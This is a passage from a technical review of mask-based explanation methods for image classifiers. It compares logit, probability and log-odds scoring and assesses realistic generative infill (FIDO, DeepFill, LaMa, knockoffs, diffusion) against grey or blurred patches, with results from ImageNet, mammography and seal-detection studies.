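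Srinivas and Fleuret compare this to activity maximisation, a technique that alters the pixels of an image to maximise one logit. They doubt that it reveals much about how the network classifies, because its results are peaks of the implicit density. The mask search can only choose which parts of a given photograph to blur, but it maximises the same quantity.

### An example with two masked images

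Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "robin" and "sparrow", and a search compares two masked versions of a robin photograph. The last row of the table shows masked image A with 2 subtracted from both logits.

| Image | Logits (robin, sparrow) | Probability of "robin" | Log-odds of "robin" | Implicit density for "robin", relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | 0.953 | 3 | 1 |
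| Masked image A | (6, 3) | 0.953 | 3 | 7.39 |
| Masked image B | (5, 0) | 0.993 | 5 | 2.72 |
| A, after subtracting 2 | (4, 1) | 0.953 | 3 | 1 |

A search that scores the logit selects A, because 6 is higher than 5, while one that scores the probability selects B. The subtraction corresponds to a function $g$ that equals −2 for A and 0 for the other two images. After the subtraction, the logit search also selects B, although no probability has changed.

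A's "robin" logit is 2 higher than the original's. By the three-part formula, the whole increase comes from the implicit density, since the probability is the same. B's logit is 1 higher than the original's, with 0.04 coming from the log-probability and 0.96 from the implicit density. The log-probability adds little because it can't exceed 0 and was already close to it. So when a classifier is confident about a photograph, searching for a logit above the original's mostly means searching for higher implicit density.

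The classifier still gives "robin" a high probability for A and B. A third masked image with logits (7, 8) would have the highest "robin" logit of all, but the classifier would give "robin" a probability of only 0.27 and label the picture a sparrow. Computing the probability of the finished composite would catch this error, but it would not reveal that A ranked above B only because of the implicit density, since A's probability is as high as the original's.

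### What each method scores

The table shows which of four methods Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies to. FIDO is the method of Chang and colleagues.

| Method | Score | Does $g$ change it? | What it compares, in terms of implicit density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 search | Probability | No | One class with all classes, for the same image |
| Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations | Logit | Yes | One image with another, for the same class |
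| Chang and colleagues' FIDO | Log-odds | No | One class with all other classes, for the same image |
| Agarwal and Nguyen's methods | Probability | No | One class with all classes, for the same image |

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives the log-odds of a class from its logits:

$$\log\frac{p(i \mid x)}{1-p(i \mid x)} = f_i(x) - \log\sum_{j \neq i}\exp f_j(x).$$

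Adding $g(x)$ to every logit raises both terms on the right by $g(x)$, so their difference stays the same. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the image's implicit density as a robin and its combined density under all the other classes. This ratio is about 148 to 1 for masked image B, compared with about 20 to 1 for the original. Any factor that multiplies the density under every class cancels out, so a blurred composite can't gain log-odds merely because its density is high under every class.

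A higher log-odds always means a higher probability, so the two scores rank any set of finished composites in the same order, but their gradients differ in length. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when the probability is 0.999. A search that uses the probability then has almost no slope to follow. This is the main practical argument for logits, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also by Lerma and Lucas, concedes that Grad-CAM may work better with them for this reason.

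But log-odds solve the same problem without letting $g$ affect the search. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* used them to choose between parts of an image that all had probabilities close to 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a language model's outputs to its training documents, shows that the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits has at least a fixed length however confident the model is, whereas that of the cross-entropy loss shrinks in proportion to $1-p$.

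Fong and colleagues define extremal perturbations for any single number a network outputs, and use the logit only in their experiments. Someone who accepts Srinivas and Fleuret's argument can therefore keep the method, including its area limit and smooth masks, and replace the logit with log-odds.

### How far training determines the logits

A defender of logit-based masks can correctly reply that a trained network's weights determine one particular $g$, so its logits are facts about that network, even if another network with the same probabilities would have different logits. But $g$ cannot affect whether the network chooses "robin" over "sparrow", so it is irrelevant to a user who wants that choice explained.

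It also matters how much $g$ varies between networks in practice. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* warns that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities around an image but very different logit gradients. There is a reason to doubt that this happens often with classifiers of the usual design. The same paper gives the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit as the predicted probability minus the target. Predictions and targets both sum to one over the classes, so these derivatives sum to zero.

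In the usual design, the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the same features. Because the derivatives sum to zero, plain gradient descent lowers some classes' weights by exactly as much as it raises the others', and the average weight over all classes stays where it started. Training normally starts from small random weights, whose average over a thousand classes is close to zero. The average logit then stays close to zero for every image, which means that

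$$f_i(x) \approx \log p(i \mid x) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log p(j \mid x).$$

Under these conditions, the probabilities almost completely determine the logits. The balance is only approximate if the training method scales the step for each weight separately. It does not apply to a fixed connection like the one Lerma and Lucas added, because training never adjusts that connection.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, report a result that fits this argument. They subtracted the average of the other classes' Grad-CAM maps from the map for one class's logit, and the map hardly changed. One would expect this if the average logit barely varies with the image. They attribute the result to the small weight each other class receives in the average.

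This weakens Srinivas and Fleuret's claim that a single logit may be uninformative about how a network classifies. It also offers a simpler answer to their question of why logit gradients look so orderly when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the implicit density of ordinary classifiers happens to resemble the density of real images, but the gradients may instead be orderly because the class probabilities are orderly too.

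Even so, the logit is a poor measure of the decision. Suppose one composite has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for "robin", "sparrow" and "finch", and another has 0.55, 0.449 and 0.001. The approximate formula gives "robin" a logit of 0.73 for the first composite and 2.17 for the second. A logit search would select the second because its much lower probability for "finch" raises the logit, even though "robin" is less probable there and "sparrow" is nearly as probable as "robin". With a thousand classes, most of the average comes from classes that nobody would consider for the picture.

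By the same formula, if the average logit is zero, the log of the implicit density equals the average of $-\log p(j \mid x)$ over all classes, up to a constant. An image therefore has a high implicit density when the classifier assigns very low probability to most classes. That need not have much to do with whether the image resembles a photograph.

### When the exponential of a logit is a density

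A density has to sum or integrate to one, which is possible only if $Z$ is finite. Suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness $x$, and the logit is $2x$. If $x$ can be any real number, the integral of $\exp(2x)$ is infinite and no density exists. If $x$ is limited to between 0 and 1, the integral is $(e^2-1)/2$, or about 3.19, and dividing $\exp(2x)$ by it gives a density.

The reading is legitimate for real images because their brightness is limited. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each usually with one of 256 values, so there are finitely many such pictures and $Z$ is finite. The problem arises only if the inputs can be any real numbers, which is how both *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* and Srinivas and Fleuret formally define them. The logits would then have to fall fast enough in every direction for $Z$ to be finite, and ordinary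 training doesn't ensure this. Even a finite $Z$ is usually impossible to compute, but comparing the densities of two images doesn't require it.

Cross-entropy training fits only the class probabilities. To fit the density as well, Grathwohl and his co-authors added a second training objective, which raises the density of the training pictures and lowers that of pictures sampled from the model. Adding this objective to the same network design lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.9%. But masks are usually used to explain networks trained without it. Srinivas and Fleuret found that an ordinary classifier gave noisy pictures a higher implicit density than clean ones.

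Researchers still interpret ordinary classifiers as density models. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), for example, reinterprets a standard classifier as an energy-based model in the same way. The disagreement is about what one learns from a density that no one has fitted to data, not about the algebra. One seems to learn very little from such a density when a mask is supposed to explain a decision.

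### Small ripples and gradient searches

Srinivas and Fleuret's second argument concerns the gradient of the loss, so it also counts against methods that score probabilities. They add a high-frequency, low-amplitude sine wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change the derivative with respect to each pixel by as much as $m\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $m$ is 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each derivative can change by as much as 100.

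Such a ripple would hardly affect a comparison of finished masks. Changing the loss by 0.001 changes a probability by about 0.1% of its value, so masked image B, at 0.993, would still score higher than A, at 0.953. A search that follows gradients is much more vulnerable, because the ripple could determine which way the mask values move at each step, and the search could stop in one of many shallow dips. Gu and colleagues' search, which draws random masks and compares their scores, would avoid this problem.

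For extremal perturbations, the ripple therefore mainly casts doubt on the claim that no smaller smooth region is sufficient, because that claim depends on how well the search worked. But the argument from $g$ also applies to finished masks, because $g$ can change a logit by any amount.

A ripple this extreme is a mathematical construction, and a search with coarse masks and random shifts would probably average much of it out. Srinivas and Fleuret also raise a more realistic concern. When a classifier is very confident, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so random variation from training can easily outweigh the useful part of the gradient. Scoring the log-odds should help, since their gradient doesn't shrink in the same way.

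### Later evidence

Later work has mostly compared logits with probabilities for gradient-based maps, so it bears on masks indirectly. Eriksson and colleagues give the most direct evidence that the choice between the two scores matters in networks no one has tampered with. They repeated experiments by Wang and Wang, using nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers and changing each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that followed the gradient of the logit raised the logit, while those that followed the gradient of the probability raised the probability and the accuracy.

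Eriksson and colleagues also tested a VGG16 network trained to recognise bird species, on photographs where its second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the top two species in each photograph. Maps based on logits highlighted much the same areas for both species, while the two maps based on probabilities were almost opposites.

They then kept only the parts of the image that a map marked as favouring a species, blurred the rest and measured how the classifier divided probability between the two species. The second choice's share averaged 0.288 at first. Keeping the parts that favoured it raised this average to 0.461 with the logit map and 0.759 with the probability map. The test favours the probability map by design, because the outcome is a probability. It is still relevant to anyone who wants to know why a classifier chose one species over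 another, since logit maps explained that choice poorly.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, report a similar problem with many widely used attribution methods, which produced nearly identical maps whatever the class. They recommend contrasting the classes, as log-odds do. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured the importance of each word in a language model's prompt, using first the logit of the next word as the score and then its probability. The rank correlation between the two sets of importance values was 0.62, so the choice of score changed the explanation considerably.

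These results don't show that probabilities are always better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM worked better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path of images worked better with logits. Logits also helped some methods locate the relevant region. A practitioner could reasonably use a logit to find an object in a picture and log-odds to explain why the classifier named it.

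Srinivas later revised the part of the theory that explains why gradients look orderly. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In a photograph of a robin, the bird would be the signal and the sky the distractor, as long as all species appear against the same kinds of sky. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier's probabilities contain only the signal, because the distractor is equally probable under every class and so cancels, as $g$ does.

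This implies that a good classifier doesn't need to model whole images. Srinivas and colleagues now link orderly gradients to the distribution of the signal, rather than to the distribution of the data as in the earlier theory. They also found that classifiers trained to resist small disturbances, unlike standard classifiers, have gradients that resemble those of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. This counts against the idea that the implicit density in the standard networks Fong and colleagues explained closely matches real photographs.

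Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the division into signal and distractor can break down when there are many diverse classes, because the background then often carries information about the class. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a mask that keeps part of the background may therefore include evidence that the classifier uses, even when the score is a probability or log-odds and the implicit density has cancelled out.

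## The view that realistic infill is needed to explain the classifier

Scoring log-odds keeps the implicit density out of a mask search, but the classifier is still run on partly blurred images. Chang and colleagues object to the blur because a classifier learns from photographs, and its training does not determine how it should respond to one with a grey or blurred patch. They call its behaviour on such inputs ill-defined and reject any explanation that relies on it.

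Their alternative starts from what it would mean for a classifier not to see part of a picture. Suppose a mask hides a robin's body and leaves the head and the branch visible. Many things could be in the hidden area, some of them more probable than others given what is visible. The prediction without the body should then be the average of the classifier's predictions over all these possibilities, weighted by how probable they are:

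$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big],$$

where $x_r$ is the content of the hidden region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the picture. If 70% of the plausible contents lead the classifier to a probability of 0.9 for "robin", and the other 30% lead it to 0.1, the average is 0.66. A blurred patch replaces this whole range of possibilities with one picture that is hardly among them.

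Nobody knows the true distribution of the hidden pixels, so Chang and colleagues substitute the distribution that an infill model has learned. They acknowledge that the explanation can only be as good as that model.

In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to the correct class for a photograph of a freight car. The probability fell to 0.003 when they turned parts of the background grey and left the car visible, but it was 0.898 when they used generative infill in the same places. Someone who saw only the grey version would conclude that the classifier can't recognise a freight car without its surroundings.

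The argument is convincing mainly if explaining the classifier means describing how it behaves on ordinary photographs, but that is what most users of these explanations want to know.

### How FIDO searches for a mask

Chang and colleagues call their method FIDO, because a generative model fills in the pixels that drop out. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can partly remove a pixel, but an infill model needs a definite set of pixels to fill in, so FIDO either keeps each pixel or removes it completely. Under the preservation objective, it searches for the probability $\theta_u$ of keeping each pixel $u$, rather than for a single mask.

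Each round begins with a batch of random masks. Each mask keeps each pixel independently with probability $\theta_u$ (a Bernoulli variable). The infill model fills in the removed pixels, and the classifier computes the log-odds of the class for each completed image. The search then adjusts the probabilities to raise the average log-odds, minus a fixed penalty for every pixel kept. All probabilities start at 0.5. After 300 rounds, which take about a minute on one graphics processor, they serve as the attribution map.

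The adjustment requires a gradient, which a coin toss doesn't have, because its result jumps from 0 to 1. FIDO replaces the toss with a relaxed version called the Concrete distribution:

$$\tilde z_u = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{v}{1-v}\right]\right),$$

where $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range, and the temperature $t$ is 0.1. For a pixel with $\theta_u = 0.6$, a draw of $v = 0.5$ gives 0.983, which is almost "keep", and a draw of $v = 0.3$ gives 0.012, which is almost "remove". Because the result changes smoothly with $\theta_u$, the search can calculate how to adjust it. The gradient is biased, since it belongs to the relaxed problem and not to the original one.

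The older restrictions on masks were still necessary with realistic infill. FIDO optimises a 56 by 56 grid of probabilities, enlarges it to the size of the picture and penalises differences between neighbouring probabilities. Without the enlargement, even the best infill model left some small artefacts outside the objects, though far fewer than a uniform average colour did.

FIDO also optimises a slightly different quantity from the one in the argument, because its search averages log-odds whereas the formula averages probabilities. Suppose a mask has two equally likely infills, for which the classifier gives "robin" probabilities of 0.999 and 0.2. The average probability is about 0.60. The log-odds are 6.9 and −1.4, and their average of 2.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.94. Averaging log-odds therefore gives heavy weight to infills that make the classifier extremely confident, and a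 mask can look sufficient because of them.

The average may also cover fewer infills than the formula suggests. One of the infill models is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. The VAE worked better when Chang and colleagues used its average prediction instead of random samples. Each mask then has only one infill, so all the variety comes from the masks.

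### What FIDO's maps achieve

Chang and colleagues ran the same search with six kinds of infill: the average colour of the training images, blur, random colour, the average of nearby visible pixels, the VAE and the Contextual Attention GAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They count the local average as generative, although it follows a fixed rule. As a preliminary check, they removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and filled them in. A ResNet classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the VAE and the GAN than with the other infills.

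They then compared the maps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using two measures on which lower is better. For localisation, they drew the tightest box around the pixels each map marked and counted an error if it did not match an annotated object box closely enough. The saliency metric, from Dabkowski and Gal, uses the same kind of box but no annotation. They cropped the photograph to the box, enlarged the crop to full size and ran the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture (or of 0.05, if the share is smaller) minus the logarithm of the class probability. For example, a crop of a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.16.

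| Map | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's mask network | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Box in the centre | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Whole picture | 59.7% | 1.029 |

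Of the six infills, the GAN gives by far the best score on the saliency metric but the worst localisation, only slightly better than a box around the whole picture. Chang and colleagues had not expected their maps to match the annotated boxes, because the maps mark a few important pixels and the boxes enclose whole objects. For instance, in a photograph of a tench, the map marked parts of the net around the fish, which the classifier may well use. The cut-off may also have contributed to the poor localisation, because FIDO's maps had a fixed cut-off of 0.5, while Chang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs for Grad-CAM and the other gradient-based maps to minimise the localisation error.

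The saliency metric is more relevant here. It doesn't reward a map for outlining the object, since the annotated boxes score 0.392, much worse than FIDO's maps. It also involves no infill, so maps made with the GAN get no direct advantage. The metric uses an enlarged crop, which consists of real pixels, though it is not an ordinary photograph.

In a removal test on 1,533 photographs, the maps from the GAN infill also lowered the log-odds with the fewest pixels replaced. Chang and colleagues admit that the test may favour these maps because it used the same GAN to replace the pixels, but the maps from the VAE and the local average also did better than those from heuristic infill.

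FIDO changes both the search and the infill, so Chang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 1,000 photographs. They found that realistic infill helped a lot, but only in a search designed for it. On the saliency metric, where lower is better, Fong and Vedaldi's search with blur scored 1.097. FIDO's search scored 0.763 with blur and −0.092 with the GAN. Fong and Vedaldi's search with the GAN scored from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the cut-off for counting half-removed pixels as missing.

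### The same methods with and without generative infill

Agarwal and Nguyen isolate the infill more directly. They make a generative version of each of three existing methods using DeepFill-v1, which Chang and colleagues call the Contextual Attention GAN.

The oldest method slides a 29 by 29 pixel patch across the picture and records how much the class probability drops at each position. The second method, LIME, divides the picture into 50 regions of similar neighbouring pixels, removes random sets of them 1,000 times, and fits a linear model that predicts the class probability from which regions are present. The model's weights form the map. Both methods normally use grey infill.

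The third method, MP2, modifies Fong and Vedaldi's search with the deletion objective. It starts with nothing removed and adds the two mask cells with the strongest gradients at each step until the class probability falls to chance. Agarwal and Nguyen designed it because adding the infill model to the original search had not made the maps more accurate. They suspected that the penalties on size and roughness left the infill with too little influence. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that the search has to suit the infill.

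Agarwal and Nguyen used 2,000 correctly classified photographs each from ImageNet and from Places365, a dataset of scenes. For each dataset, they used a separate ResNet-50 classifier and a separate copy of DeepFill-v1 trained on the same kind of images. Besides localisation and the saliency metric, they computed a deletion score. They turned pixels grey in the order a map ranked them and measured the area under the class probability curve, so a faster drop gives a lower, better score.

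| Method and infill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 | Saliency metric, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.377 |
| Sliding patch, generative | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 | 0.312 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| LIME, generative | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.116 |
| MP2, blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.089 |
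| MP2, generative | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.054 |
| FIDO, GAN | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.199 | 0.107 |
| Random map | – | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.329 |

Generative infill improved every method on every measure, including the saliency metric on Places365. The deletion scores are the most convincing evidence, because the deletion test uses grey infill and so should favour maps made with grey. Some other differences are very small. MP2's localisation error fell by 0.37 percentage points, or about seven photographs in 2,000, and LIME's saliency metric barely changed. The sliding patch with generative infill is no better at localisation than a box around the whole picture, whose error the paper gives as 38.56% in one place and 39.7% in another.

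The paper's text also claims that MP2 with generative infill had the best deletion score of all the methods, but LIME with generative infill had a lower, and so better, score on both datasets. The choice of method matters at least as much as the infill. On ImageNet, LIME with plain grey patches had a better deletion score than FIDO with its GAN.

FIDO's localisation error is much lower here than the 57.0% in Chang and colleagues' own experiment. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the photographs differ and the error for the whole picture is also lower here. But FIDO's error is now about 11 percentage points below the error for the whole picture, compared with 3 in the earlier experiment. Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best cut-off for each method on 1,000 separate photographs, so the larger gap supports the suspicion that the fixed cut-off had hurt FIDO.

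Agarwal and Nguyen attribute FIDO's remaining disadvantage to the preservation objective, which requires DeepFill-v1 to generate a background around an object, a task it was not trained for. Chang and colleagues prefer preservation because a search under the deletion objective can succeed by raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes, and because they saw more artefacts with deletion. Comparing MP2 with FIDO can't show who is right, because the two methods also search in different ways.

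### Do the maps become more stable?

Explanations that depend on arbitrary settings are hard to trust, so Agarwal and Nguyen varied the patch size for the sliding patch, the random draw of masks for LIME, and the mask resolution for MP2, and measured how much the maps changed. They compared the maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. In their appendix, they report that generative infill raised the average from 0.698 to 0.781 for the sliding patch, and from 0.553 to 0.647 for LIME with 50 patches. The largest gain was for LIME with 150 patches, from 0.163 to 0.371. MP2's average hardly changed (0.476 and 0.479), although its maps became more consistent on the other two measures they tried.

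Contrary to the other results, the rank correlation between the sliding-patch maps fell from 0.404 to 0.317 on ImageNet and from 0.452 to 0.332 on Places365. Agarwal and Nguyen describe the two versions as equal on this measure because the values varied so much between photographs.

Generative infill made LIME more stable mainly for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while grey infill gave more stable maps for birds and medium-sized objects. Agarwal and Nguyen think this difference reflects which pictures DeepFill-v1 can complete well. If so, the stability of an explanation depends partly on how well the infill model completes the picture.

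### What grey patches and blur do to a classifier

Agarwal and Nguyen also examined the classifier's top answer for each of 100,000 composites that LIME had made from 200 photographs using heuristic infill, in this case grey patches. About 20.5% of the answers were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. These three classes out of a thousand would get 0.3% if the answers were spread evenly, as they nearly were with generative infill. The classifier was apparently responding to the pattern of grey patches. Half of the 200 photographs were cases where generative infill had made LIME more stable, and half were cases where it had made LIME less stable. The percentage might therefore be different for typical photographs, but such a large excess is unlikely to disappear.

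LIME's maps vary partly because the linear model has almost nothing to learn from when nearly every composite gets a probability close to zero, whatever the mask removes. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the classifier labelled four of five composites with grey infill "paper towel". With generative infill, the probability of "kuvasz" usually stayed high but dropped when the dog's eye was missing, and the maps consistently marked the eye.

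Grey patches also made parts of the picture look important when they were not. Agarwal and Nguyen placed a 53-by-53-pixel patch outside the box around the object in 1,000 photographs. The class probability changed by 0.09 on average with grey infill and by 0.04 with generative infill. Some of the change may reflect real use of the background. But the difference between the two averages comes from the infill, because the classifier and the hidden area were the same both times.

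Blur has the opposite problem, because it can leave the evidence in place. With the blur that Fong and Vedaldi used, ResNet-50's average probability for the correct class was still 0.32 when the whole photograph was blurred, and for some photographs it was above 0.8. On such photographs, a deletion search that uses this blur can succeed only by finding a mask that misleads the classifier, because the blur doesn't remove enough of the evidence.

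It is harder to show that generative infill removes evidence better. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the gap in four ways. Inception v3 classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. With the bird removed, it still classified 26.4% correctly after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generative infill and 4.4% with noise. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that blurred and greyed-out objects remain three times more recognisable than inpainted ones. This is true of blur, but the ratio for grey is 1.5.

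Noise would be the best infill by this standard, although it looks nothing like a photograph. Accuracy can fall because the evidence is gone or because the infill misleads the classifier, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. Even perfect removal would probably leave accuracy above chance, since the visible habitat gives some information about the species. The low figure for generative infill is therefore compatible with the argument for realism but adds little support for it.

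### Knockoff infill

Generative infill can also reproduce the hidden content too closely. Suppose a mask hides one wing of a bird, and the infill model fills the gap with a near copy of the visible one. The classifier's output stays the same, so the map shows the wing as unimportant, even if the classifier relies heavily on wings. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* that generative infill therefore causes false negatives, which are relevant pixels that the map does not mark.

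They propose an infill that fits the data distribution but resembles the original as little as possible. The idea comes from a statistical method for finding which variables in a dataset matter. The method creates an artificial partner, called a knockoff, for each variable. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged, and a knockoff must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real variables provide. For handwritten digits, the knockoff of a 3 may look like an 8, and the map can then mark the strokes that distinguish the two.

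Popescu and colleagues used knockoffs in FIDO's search to explain a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They made one knockoff image for each of 2,966 correctly classified digits. With the preservation objective and a cut-off of 0.5, knockoffs had the best average saliency metric, at −0.391, compared with −0.334 for infill from a VAE and −0.228 for a heuristic that turned the removed pixels black. But for individual digits at a cut-off of 0.4, knockoffs were best only for 0, 3 and 8. The VAE was best for six other digits, and the heuristic was best for the digit 1. A knockoff failed when it was another typical example of the same digit, because the map then had no contrast to show.

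Popescu and colleagues conclude that generative infill increases false negatives. Their evidence is mostly that knockoff maps mark larger regions, including some outside the digit where extra strokes would turn it into another digit. But nobody knows which pixels the network used, so these regions could also be false positives. The concern is reasonable, and it applies to photographs at least as much as to digits, because nearby pixels in a photograph are easy to predict from each other. However, their study, which they call a proof of concept, does not test knockoff infill on photographs.

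### LaMa and diffusion models

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replace DeepFill-v1, now an old infill model, with LaMa, a newer network that can fill large gaps. They call the resulting version of LIME "LILI". They chose LaMa over diffusion models, which produce better images, because LIME typically needs 1,000 composites per explanation. LILI took about 12 seconds per picture, compared with 9 for LIME with DeepFill and 4 for ordinary LIME.

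In a picture of three rose hips, LIME's patches did not quite cover the fruit, and LaMa was good enough to reconstruct it from the traces at the edges. Lindl and colleagues therefore expand each mask by a few pixels to remove those traces too.

They measured realism using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of their features in the Inception v3 network. Zero means the two sets match. They took 10,000 real photographs and made five composites from each. The composites' distance from the real photographs was 6.7 for LaMa, 56.5 for DeepFill, and 30.5 for ordinary LIME, which replaces each patch with its own average colour. By this measure, DeepFill, the older generative infill, was less realistic than flat patches of colour.

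This is a serious problem for the claim that generative infill helps because it keeps images close to the data. It means that infill from a trained network isn't necessarily realistic. It doesn't directly contradict Agarwal and Nguyen, because their version of LIME used uniform grey patches, which are cruder than patches in matching colours.

The effect on the explanations was much smaller than the effect on realism. On 100 photographs, the average saliency metric was −1.816 for LILI with masks expanded by three pixels, −1.625 for ordinary LIME and −1.744 for the best version with DeepFill. (These values are lower than in the older studies partly because Lindl and colleagues used the best cut-off for each photograph.) The middle half of LILI's scores spanned more than 1, so a difference of 0.19 on 100 photographs is weak evidence. The researchers also tried four amounts of expansion on the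 same photographs, and the largest gave LILI a worse score than DeepFill.

Lindl and colleagues found the reverse of Agarwal and Nguyen's results on stability. They explained each of 100 photographs ten times with different random masks, and measured how well the ten rankings of the most important patches agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME with DeepFill 0.723. They suggest that ordinary LIME is more stable because it always replaces a patch with the same colour, whereas generative infill for a patch depends on which other patches are missing. The two studies used different heuristic infill and different measures of agreement, and either difference could explain the conflict. In any case, generative infill does not reliably make explanations more stable.

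*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) takes the demand for realism further. It points out that a classifier's response to grey patches may show only how it reacts to grey patches. Its version of LIME uses a generative model to produce realistic variations of the entire picture instead of hiding patches. It then measures how much each patch has changed. One variant converts the picture into a code using a normalizing flow, which is a reversible network. It shifts the code part of the way towards a random one and converts it back. Another variant adds noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it with slight random deviations.

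Changing the whole picture lets distant but related features, such as both eyes of a face, change together, whereas random patches would rarely remove both at once. Training the generative model requires the classifier's training data or similar data. Ademi and colleagues report that the explanations fit human intuition better than LIME's. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it does not establish whether they are faithful to the classifier, and Ademi and colleagues describe the method as explaining the classifier and the data distribution together.

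### Medical scans and aerial photographs

Realistic infill seems especially attractive in medicine, where a grey or blurred patch can look like a disease or like no tissue at all. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (Major, Lenis and colleagues, 2020) applies the deletion objective to a classifier that detects masses in mammograms. The infill model was trained only on healthy scans, so it always replaces removed tissue with healthy tissue. Major and colleagues therefore ask what the classifier would predict if a region were healthy, whereas Chang and colleagues ask what it would predict if it couldn't see the region, which could still contain a mass. Doctors may well find the question about healthy tissue more useful.

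Major and colleagues tested the infill on 334 scans with masses and 778 healthy ones by measuring the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random scan with a mass higher than a random healthy scan. The AUC was 0.89 for the original scans, 0.88 after infill in healthy tissue and 0.83 after infill in the masses. They take this to confirm that the infill matters only where it replaces a mass. But if the infill had removed all the evidence the classifier uses, the AUC should have dropped to around 0.5. Either much of each mass survived or the classifier also relies on other parts of the scan, and an explanation would need to show which.

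The masks covered about 2% of the breast on average. Their centres were 137 pixels from those of the annotated masses, in scans of 576 by 448 pixels. The distance was 144 to 200 pixels for class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and 163 to 166 for gradient maps. Major and colleagues did not compare their masks with masks made with blur or noise, which they consider unsuitable for medical images. The study therefore shows that a search with realistic infill can work on mammograms, but not that the realism made it better. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent medical studies, from 2024, that use infill to remove tumours or to replace lesions with healthy tissue.

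Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to examine a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. They used a segmentation model to trace the seals inside the detector's boxes, rather than searching for a mask. Of 76 test photographs, 44 had a detection with a confidence of at least 0.40.

Replacing the seals with ice or water ended all detections in 36 of the 44 photographs (82%). They then pasted the original seals onto 15 artificial backgrounds, and the detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). Most backgrounds made almost no difference, but the detector failed on 31.8% of the beach composites. They conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals and not on their surroundings. The claim about surroundings is well supported, but the claim about shape is less certain because removing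 a whole seal also removes its texture, colour and shadow.

The most useful result came from replacing seals with boats. Stable Diffusion produced a convincing boat in only 20 of 44 attempts, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those 20. A grey patch could not have revealed this weakness, and the researchers now have a specific kind of picture to add to the training data. However, similar-looking replacements could produce opposite results, so a single realistic edit is not a reliable guide to the detector's behavior. Some of the backgrounds Stable Diffusion generated, such as offices and city streets, looked real but were very unlike anything in the detector's training data.

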